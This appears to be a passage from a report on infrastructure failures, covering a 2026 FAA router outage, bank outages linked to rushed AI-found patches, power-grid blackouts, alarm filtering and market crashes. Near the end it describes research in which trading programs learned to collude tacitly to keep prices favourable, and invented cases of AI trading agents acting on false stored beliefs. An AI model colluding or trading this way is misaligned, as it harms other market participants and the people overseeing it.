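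The parties still disagree about what was wrong with the router. Its maker, Juniper, said it worked as the installer had configured it. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper wire to fibre, and said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. A day later the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation". Bedford said a fault in the main fibre line had kept the router from configuring itself properly (ABC News, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, 2026). He also said a contractor had accidentally set off the ground stop while trying to fix a network problem (Chappell, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026).

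On 2 December Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, which created a data loop, and that nobody had monitored the network adequately. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate the company. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had withheld test logs. These accounts overlap a good deal and differ mainly over who should pay for the damage. A router can be both badly configured and incompatible with the equipment around it, and either fault could send repeated messages into the network.

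One site could disturb 17 centres because they shared a network, and the flood had time to spread because it was detected slowly. The FAA has since switched off the function involved on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones. This was sensible because any of those routers might have started the same kind of flood.

Suspicion fell on AI because three days earlier the FAA had extended SMART, an $875 million AI system that predicts congestion and bad weather, to the whole country. House Democrats had asked for an audit of the system in October, partly because they worried it might invent safety-critical information. SMART only gives advice. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) explains that a team near Washington reviews its output and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers. The FAA, Homeland Security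 Secretary Markwayne Mullin and the startup that built SMART all denied any link.

Duffy's stated reason was that SMART does not connect to the two main computer systems controllers use. That argument is incomplete because the fault was in the telecommunications network, not those systems. Better evidence came later, when engineers traced the flood to two sites and stopped it by blocking them. AI therefore appears to have played no part, although the inspector general's inquiry could still add to the account.

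### The banks and the NSA network

Far less is public about the failures of the following week. On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase's customers had trouble with online banking and payments. Payments to or from Chase were also slow for some customers of Wells Fargo, US Bank and Bank of America, so this failure may have caused part of the apparent trouble at other banks. A Chase spokesperson blamed a software bug in the bank's on-premises systems. According to Lichtenberg, an FBI official traced the trouble to a software release from earlier that day.

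That evening Mullin suggested on Fox News that AI was responsible, citing an unnamed contact in the technology industry. The contact theorized that programs that write and repair code can overwhelm older systems. Mullin also expressed "98% certainty" that there had been no cyberattack and called the incidents unrelated. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that he shared the contact's intuition and doubted that anyone had fully investigated the outages. Neither offered direct evidence, and Mullin had said on the day of the ground stop that investigators had found no sign of AI-related interference.

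A more specific theory appeared on 18 November, when the Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that hurried fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems. According to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), the newspaper's sources were three unnamed people familiar with the private talks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, likewise told Forlini that badly implemented patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages.

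Warner's committee oversees the NSA, so his staff are well placed to know. But they may have heard the same briefings as the newspaper's sources, in which case the two reports are really one piece of evidence. Neither report identifies the patch or explains how it caused the failure.

Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rates the newspaper's main claim misleading because official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it. The FAA's explanation does contradict it, since that outage began with a router installation. But "contradict" seems too strong for JPMorgan's, because a "software bug" in a release from that morning could come from a security fix or a new feature, and the bank's statement does not show which.

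Six days later Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that real-time AI security patching was behind the recent banking failures. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, also reports that he said customers' money was safe. Moynihan's statement about patching is the best evidence for the theory so far, because it comes from a named executive whose bank was doing a lot of it. But it is a general statement about the industry, and a bank looks better if it failed while improving its security than if it was careless.

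Hurried patches probably contributed to at least some of the banking trouble. The claim about the NSA rests on Warner's office and unnamed sources, and the agency has reportedly given a different explanation. Neither JPMorgan nor the NSA appears to have published an account as detailed as Microsoft's. Even if the theory is correct, AI would be an indirect cause, because it found the flaws and people then installed fixes that failed. Tangermann's headline that AI caused the outages overstates the evidence.

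### How a flood of fixes can cause outages

AI models can now search large amounts of software for security flaws very quickly, but somebody has to write, test and install a fix for each flaw they find. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc cites. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff working on patches and hired 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

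Even careful fixes can break something. If each fix has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage is 16% with 170 fixes and 75% with 1,400. The risk will be lower for most organisations because they do not use every product in Microsoft's update. But the example assumes that the quality of each fix stays the same, which is doubtful when testers have eight times as much to do.

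Testing one fix at a time can also miss the combined effects of several. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that an AI tool may find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. The person who approves the fix sees the recommendation but not the systems it affects. This resembles other cases where approval by a human in the loop can be meaningless, except that here the person is approving a change to software that other systems depend on.

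The theory also explains how the outages at JPMorgan and the NSA could be related without a shared technical cause, such as the same faulty patch. If both were rushing because they feared AI-assisted attackers, that pressure alone would make failures in the same week more likely. Using different suppliers and software would give little protection against this.

### Whether fast patching is still the lesser risk

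Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, accepts that the volume of fixes is breaking things but considers this a phase organisations have to go through. Attackers can study a known flaw and use it against anyone who has not yet installed the fix. Steinhauer compares installing fixes to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects the number of fixes to peak and then fall as the underlying problems disappear.

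Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, is more concerned about the damage from haste. He thinks organisations rush because they fear a breach that is still theoretical, while their testing and installation safeguards still work at human speed. Shah likewise calls the outages "a failure of implementation". Neither recommends leaving known flaws unfixed. Both run companies that sell technology to businesses, so they have a commercial interest in calling for better tools.

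The disagreement depends on how much a delay for testing lowers the risk of an outage and how much it raises the risk of an attack. Suppose an outage would cost a bank $10 million, and five days of testing cut its probability from 2% to 0.5%. Testing then saves $150,000 on average. If a successful attack would cost $200 million and has a 0.01% chance of happening on each day of delay, the five days cost $100,000 on average, so testing is worthwhile. If AI makes attackers five times as likely to succeed, the delay costs $500,000 and the bank should install the fix at once. Nobody has published reliable figures for either effect across the banking system.

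For an ordinary office network exposed to the internet, patching quickly is probably still less risky than waiting, because staff can usually reverse a bad update within hours or days but can't take back stolen data. The choice is less clear for a plant controller, because an attacker may find it harder to reach and a failed update can stop a pump in the middle of a process.

Organisations can avoid part of the choice by installing a fix on a small share of their machines first and on the rest only after those have run normally for a while. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases like this after its 2024 failure. They work well against an update that crashes computers at once, but would probably not have caught Microsoft's July defect, which appeared only when traffic was heavy and capacity was reduced. An operator needs tests under extreme load, or some spare servers running a different version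 of the software, to protect against a dormant fault like that.

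## Power grids and water systems: lost alarms and spreading faults

Engineers design power grids to survive the loss of any one line or generator, so a large blackout usually needs more than one failure. Sometimes operators can't see what the system is doing and don't act as the problem grows, or load shifts onto the remaining equipment and overloads it. Both happened in the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which involved no AI, though conventional software played a large part.

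### How the alarms failed in August 2003

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Its control room relied on a program that raised an alarm whenever important equipment changed state or passed a limit. Shortly after 14:14, the program stalled while processing an alarm. New readings piled up until they overflowed the space set aside for them, and the operators received no further alarms.

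At 14:41 the main server running the program failed. A backup server automatically took over its work, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds to refresh.

The servers paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who had restarted the main server by 15:08. Diagnostic checks showed every expected program running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem and did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming in. The alarm program was still frozen, which the staff first learned from an operator at 15:42.

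Most of FirstEnergy's other data remained correct throughout. If operators had known the alarms had failed, they could have checked the screens by hand, though slowly. But the software had no alarm for its own failure, and without working alarms the control room looked much as it would on a quiet day.

FirstEnergy's operators received several calls that should have made them doubt their picture of the grid. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP reported that a high-voltage line had switched off and back on. FirstEnergy had no alarm for this, and its operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. A nuclear plant, field staff and the regional grid coordinators also called, but the operators relied on their outdated picture and discounted what they heard. One of those coordinators, the Midwest ISO, had a program to estimate the state of its own grid, but it gave no usable result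 in the half hour after the first major line failed.

Three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines failed between 15:05 and 15:42 because they touched trees that had grown too tall. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded. But each failure pushed power onto other lines. After the third, another large line, Sammis-Star, was overloaded, along with five smaller ones.

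Sammis-Star disconnected at 16:05:57, an hour after the first of the three failures. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have averted the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to do this, and its operators did not try to do it manually. When they told the computer staff about the alarms, only 24 minutes remained before Sammis-Star disconnected, and the amount of demand they would have had to cut was growing quickly.

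Nobody could stop the cascade after that. Within about seven minutes, 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, about 40 times what FirstEnergy would have had to cut to prevent it. Parts of the United States had no power for four days.

A separate program that sent a harmless test alarm every five minutes, and alerted the operators if it failed to appear, would have been a cheap remedy. The operators would have learned of the fault by about 14:20, 45 minutes before the first of the three lines failed.

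### A chlorine warning sent by email

A smaller accident in Germany shows the same weakness. On Friday 13 November 2026, an automatic dosing system put too much chlorine into the pool of the Hotel Ling Bao, at the Phantasialand theme park in Brühl. The fault injured 15 guests, four of whom went to hospital, according to EconoTimes' *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt* (2026). The park told the broadcaster WDR that its monitoring equipment had produced email warnings but that the Microsoft outage kept staff from receiving them. Sharma (2026) writes in *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage turned a hotel pool fault* that nobody knew anything was wrong until guests had trouble breathing.

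The dates fit the park's account. The outage began at 17:20 German time on Thursday, and the main disruption ended at 17:10 on Friday, the day of the accident. Neither EconoTimes nor Sharma gives the hour at which the chlorine level rose. An accident on Friday evening would have come just after the main disruption ended, although Microsoft was still restoring service to some customers on Saturday.

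The claim is therefore plausible, but it depends on the account of a company with an interest in sharing the blame. The hotel's mail records could settle it. Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft’s Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned*, goes too far in describing the injuries as a direct result of the outage. As Wilkins also notes, Microsoft's service did not control the dosing system. The outage blocked a warning email, which might have gone unread while people were swimming even if it had been delivered.

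None of these reports mentions AI in the dosing or warning systems, and the outage came from a dormant software defect.

A cybersecurity specialist interviewed by WDR suggested an audible alarm as a second way to alert staff. A siren beside the pool would work without the internet, but someone would have to hear it. A dosing pump that stopped automatically at a set chlorine level would avoid that problem. The choice of safeguard matters more at water utilities, which also dose chlorine automatically but serve far more people.

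### How load shifts onto the lines that remain

Suppose three equal power lines supply a city, each carrying 70 units with a limit of 100. If one trips, meaning its protective equipment disconnects it, the other two have to carry 105 each. That exceeds their limit, so one of them trips too. The last line then has to carry all 210 units, so it also trips and the city loses power.

Every line was comfortably within its limit at the start, but the group was already unsafe. If n equal lines share a total load T and each has a limit L, the group survives the loss of one only if

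T ÷ (n − 1) ≤ L

With three lines, the total load must be 200 units or less, or about 67 per line. The total in the example is 210, only 10 units over the limit. An overloaded line often takes minutes to overheat, so operators who cut 10 units of demand soon after the first line trips would keep the other 200 supplied.

Real lines do not share power equally, because more flows along paths that impede it less. Grid operators therefore use computer models to predict the effects of each possible loss. The example also fits only the later part of the 2003 blackout, because trees, not overloads, caused the first three lines to fail.

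In July 2025, a fault spread through part of the Czech power grid. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises an expert panel's findings. A broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the grid fell unexpectedly, which overloaded other lines. When an overloaded 220-kilovolt line disconnected, the area's two remaining connections tripped too. The area was then cut off from the rest of the grid with far too little generation, and it collapsed even though automatic equipment disconnected some customers to reduce demand. The panel did not list AI among the causes.

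Protective equipment can speed up this kind of spread. A relay disconnects a line when it measures low voltage and high current, the usual signs of a short circuit. During a cascade, an overloaded line can produce the same readings without a short circuit. In 2003 many relays disconnected lines for this reason. Disconnecting the lines kept them safe from damage but left the rest of the grid with fewer paths for the same power.

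### The Iberian blackout: too much voltage

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with high voltage rather than overloaded lines. Alternating-current grids carry two kinds of power. Active power runs lamps and motors. Reactive power moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it, and it strongly affects voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

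Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the final report of the 49-member expert panel. In the half hour before the collapse, operators damped two episodes of oscillation by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. Just after 12:32, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less while the voltage was rising.

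Some plants then disconnected as protection against the high voltage. They stopped absorbing reactive power altogether, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The table combines Power Magazine's account with the times in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
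| 12:33:17–18 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Both countries had automatic schemes that cut off customers in an emergency. These worked as designed, but their designers had planned for a shortage of generation. Cutting demand helps in a shortage, and it might have rescued the city with three lines. But it also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage, so it could not stop this cascade.

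Shunt reactors could have helped, but Spain's operators had to connect them by hand. They had disconnected some earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. The loss of step came 22 seconds after the first loss in the table, too soon for a person to decide and act. The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors. A simple controller that responds to measured voltage could do this without AI.

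Spain also left little or no margin between the highest voltage it allowed on its main grid and the voltage at which power plants could disconnect. The grid could reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some plants disconnected before the voltage reached those limits.

More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. Trains, traffic signals and telecommunications also failed. ENTSO-E attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, none of them an AI system. A later power cut elsewhere stalled robotaxis.

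### Data centres that leave the grid together

Large customers can also disturb a grid by disconnecting from it. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected within moments in Dominion Energy's service area, which is mainly in Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, explains how this happened in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

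A surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches at both ends tried to restore the line, which often works because many faults are brief. This fault was permanent, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. The grid's protection cleared each one correctly in less than a tenth of a second, but nearby voltage fell to 25–40% of normal each time.

Data centres have batteries that take over during such dips and backup generators for longer interruptions. Some also count the dips, and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, staying on it until somebody reconnects them to the grid by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand then left the grid and did not return for hours.

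Only the surge protector had malfunctioned. Repeated attempts to restore a line help most customers, and counting dips protects computers from an unreliable supply. In combination, they led many buildings with similar rules to disconnect from the grid at once. If the attempts had been far enough apart that no more than two dips occurred in any minute, they would not have triggered the typical rule. NERC advises grid companies to consider this spacing when they set their switches.

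When demand drops suddenly, generators produce more power than customers use, so the grid's frequency rises. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Neither reached a dangerous level in 2024, but planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, not of so many customers.

A much larger loss of demand followed on 22 July 2026, again in Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, called it the largest such event it had experienced. A mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 a.m. Data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, which raised the voltage. The high voltage then made a second group, using 1,099 megawatts, switch as well. PJM's measured demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of its total.

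The second group disconnected because earlier disconnections had raised the voltage, much as had happened with the Spanish power plants. This time the disconnections stopped spreading. PJM reduced generation and restored the balance in nine minutes, well within the 30 that the standards allow, and the grid suffered no significant harm. That is reassuring about an event of this size on a summer morning, but less so about a larger one, or one when total demand is low and the same loss would be a bigger share of it.

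PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. Their owners have little reason to change this, because switching to backup power keeps the computers running. Power Magazine points out that a data centre's own event log does not show the effects on the grid as a problem. Solar and wind plants also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and PJM and its members adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

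AI contributed to these events by adding to electricity demand, as did cryptocurrency mining and ordinary computing, and the published accounts do not give AI's share. No AI system made a mistake. AI training may also cause a different problem because its power use can swing sharply. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* (2026) reports that NERC considers those swings a "high impact" risk.

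### NERC's warnings and the rules to come

NERC issued a first alert about large loads in September 2025. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. On 4 May 2026, NERC followed with a Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It was the third alert at that level in NERC's 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

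The alert lists seven "essential actions" for companies that plan and run the grid. They should obtain realistic models of how each data centre responds to a voltage dip and study what happens if many disconnect at once. Before a new site opens, they should test it, if possible with the voltage 10% above and 10% below normal. They should also install recorders that capture its behaviour during faults and set up direct communication with its operators. A site that changes from cryptocurrency mining to AI training may need a new study, because its power use may change.

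Despite the name, the actions are not compulsory. Companies had to acknowledge the alert and, by 3 August, answer 33 questions (Morgan Lewis, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations*, 2026), but they face no penalty for not taking the actions. The alert also does not bind data-centre owners, whom NERC had not yet brought under its standards. NERC has proposed registering sites of 20 megawatts or more that connect at 60 kilovolts or above and contain more than 1 megawatt of computing equipment.

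On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC, which it oversees, to submit a first set of enforceable standards by 31 December 2026. According to PJM, that set will not specify which dips in voltage or frequency a data centre must stay connected through. Those requirements should follow in 2027 and are the most likely to prevent a repeat of July 2026, so until then the grid depends mainly on voluntary changes and on operators who can react quickly.

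### AI in grid and water control rooms

Grid operators mainly use AI to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. Water utilities use it to predict demand, find leaks and spot pumps that are about to fail. In these roles the software gives advice, and a person or a conventional controller acts on it. There is little public evidence about how often the advice is wrong or how often operators follow it without checking.

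An AI model that only advises operators can still set up a cascade. Suppose it forecasts demand of 195 units for the city with three lines. The operator checks what would happen if one line failed, finds that the other two would carry 97.5 each, and approves the day's plan. Actual demand then reaches 210, and the 7% forecast error has removed the safety margin. Repeating the check with live measurements is worthwhile because otherwise nobody would notice the problem until a line tripped.

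None of the major failures in this section began with an AI malfunction. That is weak evidence that AI is safe in control rooms, because most AI systems there have had little authority. Near misses may also go unreported, since an operator who rejects a bad forecast has no particular reason to publish it.

Researchers are testing systems with more authority. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) used recorded data from an experimental water treatment plant to simulate a tank about to pass its critical level of 1,000 millimetres. When a forecasting model predicted a breach, a language model proposed three ways of draining the tank. As in Vyas and colleagues' design, a separate program screened the proposals. It rejected any that broke fixed limits, for example by adding water, and chose the one with the lowest predicted peak water level.

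The system prevented a breach in 5 of 15 trials, and versions built on two older kinds of forecasting model did so in 4 and 2. A difference of one trial could easily be chance, and even the best version failed in two thirds of the trials. Gopali and colleagues report that the system carried out no physically invalid action. That is encouraging, but with only 15 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 18% per trial.

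The check on each proposal was also simple. It subtracted the planned drainage from the forecast, so draining 40 millimetres per step for five steps lowered the predicted level by 200 millimetres. This assumes that the valve opens and the pipe is clear. In a real plant, a stuck valve would make the proposal useless, and this check would not detect the problem.

Water systems often allow more time to correct an error than power grids do, because tanks and reservoirs store hours of supply, while a grid has to balance generation and demand from second to second. Operators on the next shift may notice a wrong pump schedule before it does any harm. Errors in chlorine dosing are harder to correct, because a utility cannot recall overdosed water once people have drunk it.

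### Filtering and ranking alarms

Alarm filtering is a tempting use of AI because operators can have too many alarms as well as too few. In 2003, the Midwest ISO received signals that circuit breakers had opened on FirstEnergy's grid, but its staff missed them. Each signal identified only a breaker, so someone had to look up which line it belonged to. At around 15:00, its software also listed several hundred potential problems at once. A program that translated the breaker signals into "major line lost near Cleveland" and displayed that at the top of the screen could have helped staff notice the loss.

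Such a program can err by showing unimportant alarms or by hiding or demoting serious ones. Good public measurements of how often either error happens in working control rooms are hard to find, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a control room receives 1,000 alarms a day, of which two are serious, making 730 serious alarms a year. Without help, the operators overlook 5% of the serious ones. An AI filter removes 95% of the unimportant alarms but also 1% of the serious ones. With fewer alarms on the screen, the operators overlook only 1% of the remaining serious ones. If the program ranks alarms instead of hiding them, the operators still find half of the serious ones that it ranks too low.

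| Arrangement | Unimportant alarms competing for attention each day | Serious alarms missed each year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 998 | 37 |
| AI hides alarms | 50 | 15 |
| AI ranks alarms and hides none | 50 at the top of the list | 11 |

On these figures, either program is much better than none. But about 96% of the alarms on the filtered screen are still unimportant, so operators may learn to ignore that screen too. The filter itself also hides about seven serious alarms a year. It sends no commands to equipment, but nobody reviews which alarms it hides.

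An alarm filter's average miss rate may also understate how badly it performs in a major cascade. Such cascades are rare, so the filter learns mostly from ordinary days. If it has learned that a burst of similar line alarms usually comes from one faulty sensor, it could hide all of them when the lines really are failing. Its miss rate could then be 1% over the year but close to 100% during the cascade.

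This is a reason to have the filter rank alarms rather than hide them, and to keep a short list of alarms, such as the loss of a major line, that no program may demote. The filter can also stall, as FirstEnergy's alarm software did, and leave operators with a screen that shows no new alarms. A regular test alarm would also reveal a stall, provided it enters the system ahead of the filter and has to appear on the operator's screen.

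## Financial markets

A mistaken trade changes the price that every other trader sees, so an automated error can spread through a market within seconds. The best-documented cases did not involve AI.

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of how many shares people will buy or sell at each price. Suppose buyers are bidding for 1,000 shares at $100, another 1,000 at $99.50 and 1,000 more at $99. A program that sells 2,500 shares by mistake uses up the first two bids and half of the third, so its last 500 shares sell at $99. The price has fallen by 1% although nothing about the company has changed.

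The lower price can trigger more sales. Some investors have placed stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls below a set level. Others have bought with borrowed money and may have to sell if their lenders demand cash when the shares lose value. Some funds automatically cut their holdings when prices swing more than usual.

### A simple model of price feedback

Suppose each 1% fall causes further sales that lower the price by another k%. Those sales cause a third fall of k × k%, and so on. For k below 1, the total fall in percent is

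1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

| k | Fall after ten rounds, counting the first | Final fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | No limit unless trading halts |
| 1.1 | 15.9% | No limit unless trading halts |

The cases are hard to tell apart in the early rounds. After three rounds the fall is 2.7% at k = 0.9 and 3.3% at k = 1.1, but only the first will stop by itself.

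The value of k depends on how much people sell after a 1% fall and on how much selling it takes to lower the price by 1%, which traders call the market's depth. If a 1% fall prompts $500 million of sales and the depth is $1 billion, k is 0.5. If half the buyers then withdraw, the depth drops to $500 million and k rises to 1, even though a 1% fall still prompts the same amount of selling.

In reality, k changes from minute to minute, and nobody can measure it reliably in advance. Bargain hunters also usually appear before a price gets near zero. The model still helps explain why the same mistake can be trivial one day and very damaging another.

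### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close 348 points lower, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US markets, investigated together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their findings.

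At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, to protect shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The investor's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the investor more than five hours.

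The program in effect used trading volume to judge how much selling the market could absorb. That often works, because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts and bought only about 200 more than they sold. Volume rose, so the program sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. The volume figure was accurate, unlike the reading from the water tank's stuck sensor, but the designers' assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers no longer held.

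By 2:45 p.m. the bids for E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. With so few bids, even a small sale could move the price sharply. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had set their systems to pause after sudden price moves, which protected each firm but took buyers out of the market. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less and others at $100,000. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled these trades, whereas most physical accidents can't be reversed.

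The large sale was probably not the only cause of the crash. A London trader later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that US authorities said had contributed to it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites research finding that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but amplified it as buyers disappeared.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million because it failed to update one server. In late July 2012, the firm was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. A technician missed one and nobody checked, as Feldman explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. That server still held old code that broke customers' orders into smaller ones. The old code once had a feature that stopped it when an order was complete, but Knight had moved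 that feature and never retested the code.

On 1 August the server began filling orders it had already filled. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* describes how 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, covering 154 stocks and over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

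Knight could have detected the fault before the market opened, because its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and its staff did not act on them. After the losses began, engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then ran the old code too, which made the problem worse.

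Knight also had a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to the program that sent orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have blocked further orders after roughly one second, long before anyone had worked out what was wrong.

### What would change if the trader were an AI

Neither case involved machine learning, but a failure that did would spread in mostly the same way. The orders would come from an authorised account, the exchange would fill them within milliseconds, the price would move, and other traders would sell or withdraw. The initial mistake would be different, and so would the difficulty of finding it.

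Knight's old code did the same wrong thing every time. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that agents built on language models may make different decisions when given identical inputs, and that a supplier may change the underlying model. Agents also keep their own memories. In an invented example, a false headline on day 1 leads an agent to store the belief that a company's outlook is good. Over the next four days, it buys 3,000 shares in two purchases. Nobody looks into the purchases until day 9, by which time they have lost money. Correcting the headline on day 2 might not have removed the belief.

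It is still hard to determine why an AI agent failed. In one benchmark that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of runs with several agents, but identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2%. A trading firm should therefore stop the agent before looking for the cause.

Tests on past data can also make an AI trader look safer than it is. One language model named COVID-19 as a risk when it read company announcements from 2019, because its training data included text from later years. One study found that the Sharpe ratios of language model traders, which compare returns with their variability, fell by 51% to 62% on data from after their training ended. A model that has read about the crash of March 2020 may do well when tested on that crash but badly in the next one.

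### Whether AI traders sell together

The evidence on whether language model traders herd is mixed. Ren and colleagues report simulations in which these traders herded and produced bubbles, but also experiments by Federal Reserve economists in which they herded less than people did.

The Federal Reserve experiments repeated an earlier laboratory study but replaced the human subjects with language models. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and saw what earlier traders did. Herding means ignoring the hint and copying the others. The models followed their own hints more often than people had, although instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd when herding was rational.

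Two simulations from 2025 also had mixed results. In Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, models followed the strategies in their instructions, and their trading produced both sensible price changes and bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, by Henning and colleagues, found that models priced an asset close to its underlying value and formed smaller bubbles than people typically do.

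These results are encouraging about copying, but AI traders can also sell together without watching one another. If a hundred funds share a model, as some water utilities do, they may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each fund would sell $10 million after misreading a news item, and the chance of a misreading is 10%. With independent models, the funds would typically sell about $100 million in total. With one shared model, they would usually sell nothing, but one time in ten they would sell $1 billion at once. The average is the same, but only the shared model can start a crash. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, calls flash crashes from such correlated signals mechanistically plausible, though nobody has yet measured the risk in a real market.

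Markets could be calmer if traders used different AI models. Suppose a 1% fall in share prices prompts some programs to sell $500 million of shares, while others buy $300 million because their models rate the shares as underpriced. Net sales are then $200 million. If every $1 billion of net sales lowers prices by 1%, the initial fall causes a further fall of 0.2%, rather than 0.5% without the buyers. More capable models may be better at identifying underpriced shares, but this helps only if their owners let them keep buying in a crash. In the 2010 flash crash, many firms' trading systems stopped.

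### Collusion between learning programs

Traders collude tacitly when they keep prices favourable to themselves without an agreement. Aldridge describes research by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs learned to do this by trial and reward. In some conditions, each program learned that aggressive trading would trigger a reaction from the others. In other conditions, all the programs made the same learning error and became too cautious, which had a similar result.

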